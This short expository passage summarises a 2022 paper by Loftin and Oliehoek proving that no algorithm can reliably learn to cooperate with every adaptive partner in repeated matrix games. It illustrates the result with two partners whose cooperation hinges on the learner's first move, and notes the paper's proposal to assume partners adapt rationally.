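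*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that no algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with all adaptive partners in a repeated matrix game, even when each partner is sure to cooperate with some stationary strategy. For example, suppose one partner cooperates forever if the learner's first action is left and never cooperates if it is right, while another does the reverse. Any first action permanently rules out cooperation with one of the two. The paper suggests assuming instead that a partner adapts only in ways that are rational for it, which would exclude partners that give up a shared reward because of a single early move.
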